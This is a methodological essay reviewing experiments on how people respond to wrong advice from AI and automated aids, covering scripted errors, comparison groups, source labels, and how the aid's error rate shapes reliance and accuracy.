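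All of an aid's advice can rest on the same mistake. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians decide whether to give an unproven drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, and the physician learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

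The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Since the drug worked equally well for both groups, the label led each physician to treat about ten fewer patients in the second group, and about five fewer recovered as a result. Physicians then rated the drug from 0 to 100, where 50 was correct, and gave it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. In the second experiment, 118 other physicians used a drug that did nothing, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. They still rated it 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

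Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's classification, but the evidence physicians saw depended on their own treatment choices. A physician who treats 27 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients sees only three untreated patients, which is almost nothing to compare the drug against. The ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 are close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered, so physicians may have reported the recovery rate instead of the drug's effect. Limited evidence doesn't fully explain the result, because in the second experiment physicians typically left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and could have seen most of them recover. A researcher could distinguish people who ignored the evidence from people who never saw it by adding a group that watches the outcomes of a fixed set of treated and untreated patients.

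The authors name further limits. The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the labels, and had no information on whether anyone had validated the AI, so many probably assumed that someone had. They also could not detect the error from any single patient, only by keeping count across patients, which is a different skill from spotting a wrong diagnosis in a chart.

### Wrong answers from a chat assistant

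A chatbot must respond to whatever participants type, so the researcher has to decide how much of the conversation to control. Fixing the responses in advance gives everyone the same error but leaves follow-up questions unanswered. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, answers with explanations led people to ask fewer follow-up questions and to rely more on incorrect responses. Researchers cannot measure that effect if participants cannot ask follow-up questions.

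Another method is to change one claim in a real model response. This keeps the model's tone and the accurate text around the error, but the researcher also has to change everything that depends on the altered claim. If the first paragraph gives the wrong dose but the weekly total in the third still matches the original dose, an attentive reader has a clue that the real error would not have contained. Blanchard and colleagues report that people rely less on wrong answers that contain noticeable inconsistencies, so careless editing will make participants look more vigilant than they are.

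Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), instead instructed a live model to give wrong answers. They embedded GPT-4o in a survey of seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Hidden prompts made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short rationale. Participants could also ask it anything else, or not use it at all.

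In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant. Those working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the assistant was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when they did, they adopted 79.8% of its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption "cognitive surrender".

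That 79.8% includes people who would have fallen for the tempting answer by themselves. The narrower figure, the share of right answers lost because of the assistant, has to be estimated. Access to a wrong assistant lowered accuracy by 14.3 points overall, but participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If the assistant had no effect when the chat stayed closed, it lowered accuracy by 14.3/0.528, or about 27 points, when the chat was open. People working alone got 45.8% right, so about 59% of the right answers were lost. The share would be higher if the people who opened the chat were weaker at puzzles than average. The effect is large even by this narrower measure, though 79.8% overstates it.

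A model instructed to give wrong answers may concede when a participant objects, so the participant no longer faces the error. Fixed text avoids this problem. If 30 participants adopt the wrong answer in 100 error trials and 10 others challenge it until the model concedes, dropping those 10 trials as failed manipulations raises the adoption rate from 30% to 33%, because it removes the people who were checking. The researcher should keep those trials in the main analysis and report how often the model conceded. Prompting the model to hold its position avoids concessions, but participants then face an assistant that concedes less readily than the one they use at home.

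### Would a real system make this mistake?

The usual objection to scripted errors is that current models don't make them. This applies to Shaw and Nave's puzzles, since a 2026 model would be unlikely to get the bat-and-ball problem wrong. Their experiment measures what people do when an assistant gives the tempting wrong answer, but not how often an assistant would give it. Solan reports a related caution from Teng's team, who used wholly correct or wholly incorrect explanations to make effects easier to detect. The team acknowledges that this may exaggerate the harm from real AI output, which is more mixed.

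Defenders of scripting reply that natural errors are too rare to study, and a simple calculation supports this claim for live use. If an aid is wrong on 2% of tasks and each person does 20 tasks, participants see an average of 0.4 errors each, so collecting 200 error trials takes 500 people. If each person instead sees four scripted errors, 50 people are enough.

The reply is weaker when errors are collected in advance, because the model can work through thousands of cases before any participant arrives. The difficulty is then finding enough cases with trustworthy answers. The model that Xu and colleagues used erred on 31% of questions, so collecting 40 errors that most unaided people would avoid takes about 450 questions. With a model that errs on 2% of questions, it would take about 7,000, assuming the same share of errors is usable. It would take even more if the errors that remain in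 better models are on questions that people find harder. Natural errors are therefore feasible in fields with large banks of checked answers, such as medical exams, but much less so where an expert has to verify each case.

A researcher who has to script errors can still test whether people follow them as often as natural ones. The study can include some natural errors too, match the two sets on unaided accuracy, and assign them at random. Suppose each set has 200 trials in which the person's first judgment was right, and people switch to the aid's wrong answer in about 35% of them. The difference between the two rates then has a margin of error of about 9 points, or more if the same people contribute several trials. A 15-point gap would show up clearly, but a 5-point gap would not. If people follow 50% of the scripted errors and 35% of the natural ones, the scripted errors exaggerate how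 often people are misled, but a comparison of two interfaces may still hold if the same interface does better with both kinds of error.

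## Choosing the comparison for wrong-advice trials

Researchers have to decide what to compare people's responses to wrong advice with. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) asked 370 students to screen sixteen job applicants, with at most 45 seconds for each two-page résumé. When the advice was wrong, the students' answers were wrong 42% of the time, compared with 32% in a group that saw no advice, so the advice accounts for only about 11 of the 42 percentage points.

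A group without advice is one possible comparison. Three others are common, and each answers a different question.

| The comparison group gets | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| no aid | Do people do worse with the wrong advice than they would alone? |
| an aid that is always right | How much would people gain if the errors disappeared? |
| the same advice, credited to a person | Does it matter that the advice seems to come from a machine? |
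| the same wrong advice from another version of the aid | Does the other version help people resist errors? |

### The same events with and without an aid

The no-aid comparison goes back to cockpit research. Skitka describes an experiment of this kind in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier of the agency's Ames Research Center. In it, 80 students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned this group that the monitor could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The other half had only the gauges and map.

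The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), and students without it missed 0.18 (3%), so the monitor's silence caused students to miss about 39% of the events they would otherwise have caught. Skitka counted any response, even a wrong one, as noticing the event, so this measures attention rather than skill. In her discussion, she gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, although 2.44 misses out of six implies 59%, but the gap between the groups is large with either figure.

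On six other events, the monitor gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or map. Students followed 3.92 of the six on average, and 23% followed all of them. Yet students estimated on average that the monitor's instructions were right 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%.

Skitka reported no comparison for these commission errors, reasoning that nobody can follow a wrong instruction without an aid to give one. But students without the monitor can still press the same wrong button at the same moment, and a researcher can count how often they do. Her totals allow a rough check. The unaided group responded correctly to 83.68 of the 100 events and to 71.85 of the 88 on which the aided group's monitor worked properly, which leaves 11.83 correct responses to the 12 error events. Either unaided students almost never pressed the wrong button, or Skitka automatically counted their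 responses to these events as correct. In the first case, nearly all of the 3.92 errors were due to the monitor.

The same comparison also shows why the monitor might be worth having. Across all 100 events, the aided group did better than the unaided group, with 88.67 correct responses. It gained about 11 on the 88 ordinary events and lost about 6 on the 12 error events. In the résumé experiment, three quarters of the advice was right, and the gains from right advice and losses from wrong advice almost cancelled out, so the group with advice did no better or worse overall than the group without it. Researchers therefore need to compare the aided and no-aid groups on the error trials and on all trials. The no-aid group can also provide a baseline when participants answer only once, after seeing the advice.

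### Comparing with an aid that makes no errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues compared flawed advice with error-free advice. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

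Graders scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing each physician's group. Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the single most likely diagnosis, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

Averaging over all six cases dilutes the effect, because only three contained errors. If the planted errors did not affect the other three, a 14-point gap over six cases means a 28-point gap over the three with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those physicians, they lost about 40 points on average on the flawed cases.

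The size of the gap also depends on the scoring. The AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify* (2025), the plan registered before the trial began, gives at most two points for the top diagnosis. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's public record, gives up to 18 points for it and one point for each plausible diagnosis on the physician's list. If a planted error steers people to a wrong top diagnosis, the same behaviour produces a much larger gap under the second scheme.

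According to the record, the researchers also planned to measure automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, by the difference in scores between the two groups. That difference combines how much correct advice raises people above their unaided level and how much wrong advice pushes them below it. The trial can't separate these effects because it had no group without ChatGPT. Cecil and colleagues can, because each of their five experiments included a group without advice. The last two columns of the table show differences from that group.

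| Experiment | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: students | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% | 4.6 | 10.6 |
| 1b: personnel staff | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% | 3.2 | 12.3 |
| 2a: some advice with heatmaps | 70.6% | 78.4% | 61.1% | 7.8 | 9.5 |
| 2b: as 2a, different time limit | 72.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% | 4.3 | 10.6 |
| 2c: some advice with charts | 72.0% | 76.9% | 63.0% | 4.8 | 9.1 |

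The gap between right and wrong advice was 14 to 17 points in every experiment, and the loss from wrong advice made up 55% to 79% of it. The share could be quite different for physicians using GPT-4o. If physicians in the flawed group did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they averaged about 62% on the three flawed ones. The errors lowered their scores by about 18 points if they would have scored 80% on those cases without help, but if they would have scored 62%, they lost only the help that correct advice would have given them.

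The same ambiguity affects a striking result in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Part of that gap of about 60 points probably comes from right suggestions helping readers who would have struggled alone.

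### Bad information or a bias towards machines

The medical researchers Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the Pakistani trial's conclusion about its 14-point gap. In their view, the gap shows what bad information from any source does to a diagnosis, so it is not evidence of a bias towards machines. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter, or hears one from a senior colleague, may also be misled.

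The objection is sound as far as the design goes, since both groups received advice from ChatGPT and differed only in whether it contained errors. It also applies to Skitka's claim that automation bias is unique to automated settings, because her unaided students had no one announcing events. A human assistant who usually announced events but missed six might have made students just as inattentive. Other scenario studies in her report addressed part of this problem by presenting automated and other information equally prominently, to find out whether people fail to look for contradicting evidence or see it and follow the automated information anyway.

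To separate the effect of bad information from the effect of the AI label, the experiment needs a group that sees the same wrong recommendations, word for word, credited to a human expert. A second added group sees the error-free recommendations credited to the same expert, which shows whether the name itself changes scores. If ChatGPT's errors lower scores by 14 points and the same errors credited to an expert also lower them by 14, the label makes no difference and the drop comes from the bad information. If the expert's errors lower scores by only 5 points, the other 9 come from how physicians treat advice they believe a machine produced.

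This design needs many more physicians. The original gap had a margin of error of about 5.7 points with 44 people. Doubling the trial to 88, with 44 under each label, would measure each label's gap with that same precision, but the difference between the two gaps would have a margin of about 8 points, so the trial could miss a machine effect that accounted for half of the original gap.

How much the objection matters depends on the claim. A hospital deciding whether to introduce a chatbot needs to know whether the chatbot's errors will mislead physicians, even if a colleague's errors would mislead them too. The objection matters more when choosing a remedy. If people defer to machines in particular, teaching them about machine errors could help, but if they defer to any confident diagnosis, training aimed at AI may not change that habit.

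### Identical advice under two labels

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already used such labels in *Do as AI say*, an experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who were less expert at reading chest X-rays. Each participant reviewed eight X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the participants read that it came from "CHEST-AI" and half that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. The first label was false, which raises the question of deception. Participants also read that their source performed on par with experts in the field. Without that detail, physicians might have followed one source more often because they assumed it was more accurate.

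Each participant saw only one label, because the researchers feared that someone who saw both might deliberately adjust their ratings to fit their views about AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but the label made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy in either group of physicians. Wrong advice affected accuracy under both labels. The study's breakdown of individual results implies that radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 62%.

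These results support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, though not conclusively. Each participant saw only two wrong diagnoses, so radiologists gave about 138 responses to wrong advice under each label. With acceptance near 50%, the difference between labels has a margin of error of about 12 points, and somewhat more because each radiologist contributed two responses, so the study could have missed a modest bias for or against machines. Attitudes towards AI may also have changed since 2021, when few physicians had used a chatbot that could discuss a diagnosis.

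The résumé experiments included the same kind of comparison, crediting the advice either to a new colleague called Julia Schmid or to screening software called AI-Hire. Students were right 70.4% of the time when the advice carried the colleague's name and 67.4% when it carried the software's. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for characteristics such as attitudes to AI and work experience. Personnel staff were right 67.0% of the time with the colleague's name and 68.1% with the software's.

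People's ratings of advice are a poor substitute for measuring whether they follow it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated identical advice about a quarter of a standard deviation more reliable when they thought a human had written it. But in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice. The second experiment used only correct advice, so it can't show whether either label makes people more likely to accept an error.

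Gaube and colleagues did not include a group without advice, arguing that checking a suggested diagnosis is a different task from producing one from scratch. That is a reasonable defence if the question is about the source of the advice, but measuring harm still requires a baseline, because physicians who reject a suggestion have to produce a diagnosis themselves. The study scored any rejection of a wrong suggestion as correct, even if the physician's alternative was also wrong. This affects both source labels equally, but makes physicians look more accurate on the wrong-advice cases than they were.

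### Comparing two versions of an aid

Many studies give everyone an aid that errs and vary something about it. In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students flew four simulated flights, alone or in pairs, with the same monitor. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction. Training also varied. Some students learned that they could check the monitor's instructions, some learned that they must, and some learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

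Neither the prompt nor a second crew member reduced errors of either kind. Students trained about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told they must check and 3.84 for those told they could check. The training did not reduce omissions. This design can rank the arrangements, but without an unaided group it can't show how many of the remaining errors were due to the monitor.

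The successor to the Pakistani trial has the same limit. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them with planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a "nudge" that showed ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers computed each rating by averaging the ratings of three other language models. The nudged group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

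The two trials used different models and different physicians, so comparing this result with the 14-point gap doesn't establish that the nudge undoes half of the harm. Measuring how much harm remains would take a third group that received either error-free recommendations or none. The word "nudge" is also a little misleading, since a red light adds a second opinion on the case as well as reminding the physician to be careful. A group that saw only the benchmark figure would show whether physicians became more careful or simply followed the traffic light.

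Adding groups leaves fewer participants in each. If the 72 physicians had been divided into four groups instead of two, a comparison between any two groups would have had a margin of error of about 9 points, and a difference of 7.6 could have been due to chance. One way to reduce the number of participants needed is to have each one supply a baseline. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a trial in which clinicians first diagnosed two cases without help and were right 73% of the time. They then diagnosed six more, some with an AI model and some with a deliberately biased version of it. Accuracy rose to between 75.9% and 77.4% with the standard model and fell with the biased one. Two cases are too few to measure one person's accuracy well, but across a large group they give a usable average. Because the unaided cases always come first, though, the effects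 of practice and fatigue can be mistaken for effects of the aid unless another group continues without it.

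## Setting the aid's error rate

In the first résumé experiment, right advice raised students' accuracy by 4.6 points and wrong advice lowered it by 10.6. These effects almost cancelled out because a quarter of the advice was wrong. If the students' reactions to each kind of advice had stayed the same, the aid would have raised accuracy by about 3 points with 10% of the advice wrong, and lowered it by 3 points with half of it wrong. The researchers' choice of error rate therefore largely determined whether the aid would look useful.

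The error rate, written e below, is the share of trials on which the aid is wrong. It sets how much the trials with right and wrong advice each count in an average over all trials. It also changes behaviour, because people check an aid more when they expect it to fail.

### What the rate does to the averages

Let R be the share of right advice that people follow and W the share of wrong advice that they follow. How often people agree with the aid is then a weighted average of the two:

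Agreement = (1 − e) × R + e × W

When there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer, so:

Final accuracy = (1 − e) × R + e × (1 − W)

In the used-car study, Mishra and colleagues fixed the error rate at exactly 25%. Participants rejected right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. Since the advice was right on 75% of trials, they rejected 20.8/75, or about 28%, of the right advice and 9.7/25, or about 39%, of the wrong advice. They therefore accepted about 72% of the right advice (R) and about 61% of the wrong advice (W). Participants answered only once, so W overstates overreliance in the narrow sense.

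Mishra and colleagues conclude that overriding the aid was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. That is true at the aid error rate they used. The table shows what the same participants would have done at two other rates if R and W had stayed the same. All columns except the first are shares of all trials.

| Error rate | Advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Final accuracy |
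|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71.7% | 26.3% | 1.9% | 70.6% |
| 25% (the study) | 69.5% | 20.8% | 9.7% | 63.9% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 13.9% | 19.4% | 55.5% |

At a 5% error rate, overriding the aid would introduce about 14 errors for each one it corrected. At 50%, it would correct more errors than it introduced. Agreement would hardly change across the three rows, so a study that reported only agreement would not show this difference.

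Comparisons between interfaces also depend on the aid's error rate. Showing participants the separate assessments from photographs and specifications raised R from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 41.9% to 35.8%. At a 25% error rate, these changes raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which fell just short of statistical significance. At 5%, the gain would be about 4.4 points. Above about 45%, the same changes would reduce accuracy. Mishra and colleagues measured "appropriate reliance" as final accuracy, so their ranking of the interfaces holds only for error rates below that level.

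Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn against judging an interface by agreement alone or by accuracy alone. In their example, an aid is right on seven of ten two-option decisions, and a person follows its advice seven times. The person scores ten if they follow all seven correct recommendations, but only four if they follow the three wrong ones and four correct ones.

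Many papers report agreement, accuracy and the error rate but not W. For two-option tasks, a reader can recover it. Subtracting the second formula from the first leaves e × (2W − 1), so:

W = 1/2 + (agreement − accuracy) / 2e

For the used-car study, this gives 0.5 + (69.5 − 63.9)/50, or 61%, as before. The method becomes unreliable when errors are rare. At an error rate of 2%, misstating agreement by one percentage point changes the estimate of W by 25 points.

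### When checking pays

Suppose a participant can either copy the advice or check it first. The aid is wrong with probability e, a check catches an error with probability d, a right answer is worth v, and the time and effort of checking amount to a loss of c. Checking helps only when the aid is wrong and the check reveals it, so its average benefit is e × d × v. Checking is therefore worthwhile when e is greater than c/(d × v).

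If d = 0.8, v = 10 pence and c = 2 pence (the value of eight seconds of work at £9 an hour), the threshold is an error rate of 2/(0.8 × 10) = 25%.

| Over 20 cases | Copying every time | Checking every time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of advice wrong | 190p | 198p − 40p = 158p |
| 50% of advice wrong | 100p | 180p − 40p = 140p |

A participant who copies every answer from an aid with a 5% error rate accepts one wrong answer in 20 cases and ends up 32 pence better off than if they had checked them all. This is a sensible use of limited attention, and presumably what the aid's developers wanted. At a 50% error rate, a participant who copies every answer accepts ten wrong ones and ends up 40 pence worse off than if they had checked. Grading by outcome counts errors against both participants, but only the second would have earned more by checking. If a study finds that people follow 60% of wrong advice,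 readers need to know the aid's error rate to tell whether this is a failure of judgment.

The calculation optimistically assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject right advice. If a check makes people reject right advice 5% of the time, each check also loses (1 − e) × 0.05 × v on average, and the threshold rises from 25% to about 29%. The used-car participants were much further from the ideal, rejecting 39% of wrong advice but also 28% of right advice. People with those rejection rates do better than someone who copies every time only if the aid errs on more than 28/(28 + 39), or about 42%, of cases, even if checking takes no time or effort. At a 25% error rate, they scored 64%, while copying every time would have scored 75%.

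Researchers set the effort of checking (c) and the value of a right answer (v) as well as the error rate (e), sometimes without meaning to. Mishra and colleagues paid a fixed £2.50, so a right answer earned nothing extra. They also made participants look at each listing for at least 20 seconds, so checking took almost no extra time. Participants who want to finish early have quite different incentives from an appraiser who loses money on an overpriced car. It is therefore useful to time people in the pilot as they check advice, and to estimate the threshold before fixing the error rate.

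### Experiments that varied the rate

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarises the oldest evidence, which comes from studies of people who supervise automatic systems. In one study, people detected more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable, but even at low reliability they detected fewer than people who did the monitoring by hand.

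Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that this effect depended on whether people had other tasks to do at the same time. Those who did monitored worst when the automation's reliability was high and constant, but reliability made no difference when monitoring was the only task. The threshold model may explain this. Someone with a single task gives up nothing by watching the gauges, so c is close to zero and checking is worthwhile at almost any error rate. Someone who is also steering takes attention away from it with every check, so c is higher. Many online experiments give participants only one task, so they may find a smaller effect of the error rate than there would be in a busy workplace.

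The reason constancy matters is less clear. Perhaps people stop looking once the automation has behaved the same way for a while, and look again when its reliability changes. Whatever the reason, researchers should state whether the error rate stayed the same throughout the session. The placement of individual errors within the sequence is a separate decision. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also found that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less effectively.

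*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments in which participants recruited online judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They judged 84 pairs alone, then another 84 with a "same" or "different" decision from a simulated facial recognition system. During the second set, the control group instead saw a message that the system was offline.

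The simulated decisions came from a real system, but that system had classified all 168 pairs correctly. To create errors, Carragher and Hancock reversed its decision on the pairs where it had come closest to being wrong. Their versions of the system made between 2 and 38 errors in 84 pairs:

| Experiment | Aid's accuracy | Errors in 84 pairs | Participants knew the accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, 1b | 97.6% | 2 | yes |
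| 2a | 92.9% or 54.8% | 6 or 38 | yes |
| 2b | 92.9% or 54.8% | 6 or 38 | no |
| 3 | 90.5% | 8 | yes |

In experiment 1a, the 53 people with the aid improved from 75.5% to 83.5% correct, while the 46 people in the control group stayed at 75%. Participants knew that the aid alone scored 97.6%. With so few aid errors, overall accuracy depends almost entirely on how people treat correct advice. Whatever people with the aid did on the two pairs it got wrong, they must have rejected between 14% and 17% of its correct decisions to score 83.5%.

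On the pairs where the aid was wrong, the aided group's accuracy fell by about 10 points from their accuracy when working alone, while the control group's rose by about 1 point. This estimate is rough because it rests on four pairs of faces, two for each participant. Still, the result shows that the same people can underrely and overrely in one session, even with an aid they know to be right 97.6% of the time.

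Experiment 2 varied the aid's error rate. People relied more on the system that was 93% accurate than on the one that was 55% accurate, even when nobody had told them how accurate it was, according to the summary in Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. They did not adjust fully, and still did significantly worse on pairs with wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a similar result by Dunning and colleagues (2024), whose participants quickly came to over-rely on highly accurate automation and under-relied when its reliability was low.

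Experiment 3 placed the eight errors either on pairs that people find hard or on pairs that more than 89% of people get right alone. Participants often failed to correct even the errors on the easy pairs. The threshold model makes this less surprising, because with d as high as 0.9 and the values of v and c used above, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate exceeds 22%. This aid's error rate was 9.5%.

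Raising the number of errors from 6 to 38 also changes the kind of error if the researcher picks errors by how close the real system came to making them. The first six are the most natural mistakes, and the next 32 are pairs the system got right with increasing confidence. Any difference in W between the two versions then mixes the effect of the rate with the effect of different cases. Researchers can avoid this by including the same core error cases, matched on unaided accuracy, at every rate, comparing W only on those cases, and using the additional errors only to set the rate.

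### Stated and experienced accuracy

Participants can learn an aid's accuracy from a figure the researcher gives them or from using the aid, and these sources can conflict. Yin and colleagues (2019) found that trust in a model depends on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy people observe, and that the effect of stated accuracy can change with observed accuracy.

Participants learn how reliable an aid is most easily when the researcher gives feedback after each trial. In a face-matching study by Fysh and Bindemann (2018), participants who had just completed a round with feedback and only correct labels relied on the labels more, and then made more errors when wrong labels appeared.

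Without feedback, people can still judge the aid by how often it agrees with their own opinion. Carragher and Hancock's participants were right about 75% of the time alone. If their errors were unrelated to the aid's, the 93% system would have agreed with their own opinion on 0.93 × 75% + 0.07 × 25%, or about 71% of pairs, and the 55% system on about 52%. People could easily notice that difference over 84 pairs, which may be how participants in experiment 2b worked out which system they had. The 97.6% system would have agreed on about 74% of pairs, and hardly anyone could tell 74% from 71%. Participants who get no feedback can therefore recognise a terrible aid, but they probably have to rely almost entirely on the stated accuracy to distinguish a good one from a very good one.

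Kokje and colleagues varied an aid's stated accuracy without changing the aid itself. They showed 94 students 192 pairs of faces in four blocks, one of which had no aid. In the other three, the same facial recognition model gave advice that was right about 93% of the time, but the screen gave its accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown. The faces shown with each stated accuracy varied between participants. The estimates below are calculated from the odds ratios in their statistical model and apply to a typical participant judging a typical pair.

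| Accuracy shown on screen | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 27% |
| 70% | 6% | 21% |
| unknown | 5% | 20% |

The pattern is plausible, since people followed wrong advice most often when the screen showed the highest figure, but the evidence for it is weak. The overall test found that the figure affected responses to right and wrong advice differently, but no comparison between two particular figures was statistically significant. Only 14 of the 192 pairs had wrong advice. A companion paper, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), summarises the earlier result more confidently, saying that participants followed the advice more when the implied accuracy was high and less when it was low.

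Each student also saw all the figures in turn, so they may have acted the way they thought a "70%" block called for. Showing each participant only one figure would avoid this but require many more people.

#### "80% correct" or "20% wrong"

Earlier studies disagree about whether equivalent statements of an aid's accuracy lead people to behave differently. Lacson and colleagues (2005) found that describing a diagnostic aid as 80% correct or as 20% incorrect changed how people used it. Kim and Song (2020, 2023) found no difference between the two wordings, but people who saw either figure trusted the aid less and accepted its advice less often than people who saw no figure.

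Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the comparison with 175 students who sorted fictitious tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An aid labelled each of 60 samples "positive" or "negative". It was wrong on ten, all with 40% dark and 60% light cells. One group read that 20% of the aid's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy.

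In the second half of the ten error trials, the students who had read "20% wrong" made fewer mistakes than those who had no information. The "80% correct" group fell between them and did not differ detectably from either. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error works better than emphasising accuracy, but their data support only the claim that a warning about errors works better than saying nothing.

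Afterwards, students estimated how often the aid had been wrong, which was 16.7% of the time. Students given no information guessed 22%, those who had read "20% wrong" guessed 27%, and those who had read "80% correct" guessed 35%, although that wording also implies a 20% error rate. Skitka's students also overestimated their monitor's error rate. People in both experiments still followed wrong advice, so a low opinion of the aid's overall record does not by itself make people catch its errors.

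The tissue samples also show that a single error rate can describe an aid badly. The aid was always wrong on samples with slightly more light cells than dark and never wrong on the other five types. Under the threshold example, its overall error rate of 16.7% would favour copying, but checking would have been worthwhile for every sample of the type it got wrong. Experimenters should therefore report the error rate for each recognisable type of case along with the average. Participants who are told only that an aid is "20% wrong" don't learn which cases to distrust.

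Leaving out the figure does not create a neutral condition, because participants then make their own assumption, which can be higher or lower than the truth. In Vicente and Matute's study, the students given no information followed wrong advice most often, while in Kokje's, participants followed it least often in the "unknown" block. Researchers can also give a warning without a figure. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, participants adopted less of the aid's bias after a general message that AI can make mistakes. In their third, people who had read such a warning still made more errors than people working without the aid.

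### Choosing a rate

Researchers studying how an aid affects its users should match its error rate in the experiment to its error rate in use. Carragher and Hancock criticise two earlier face-matching studies for failing to do this. In one, the labels were right on 60% of trials, wrong on 20% and "unresolved" on the rest, and in the other they were right on half. European rules require automated border gates to wrongly accept fewer than 0.1% of mismatched faces and wrongly reject fewer than 5% of genuine ones. People may treat labels that are wrong half the time as noise, and that behaviour is poor evidence of how a border guard treats a gate that is almost always right.

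Matching the aid's real-world error rate can require a very large sample. If each participant judges 42 mismatched pairs and the aid wrongly accepts 0.1% of them, 24 people together see about one such error, and collecting 200 takes about 4,800 people. In their companion study, Kokje and colleagues used a workable compromise, with errors that were uncommon but still frequent enough to observe. Their aid was a real model that was right on 92.5% of pairs, with three errors in every block of 40, and they told participants that it could be wrong but not how often.

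Testing several error rates shows whether behaviour changes between them. Each participant should see only one rate, because using a bad aid can affect how someone uses the next one. The most informative design varies the real rate and the stated rate separately. For example, four groups could use an aid that is wrong on 5% or 25% of cases, and read that it is wrong on 5% or 25%. Comparing groups with the same stated rate shows what people learned from experience, and comparing groups with the same real rate shows the effect of the stated rate. Two of the four groups read something false, so researchers need to settle whether that is permissible before the study begins.

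Researchers who test three or more error rates can report R and W as curves. In a hypothetical example, people follow 60% of wrong advice when the aid errs on 5% of cases, 40% when it errs on 25%, and 20% when it errs on 50%. Although W falls steadily, the number of wrong recommendations they follow per 1,000 cases rises from 30 at the lowest error rate to 100 at each of the other two.

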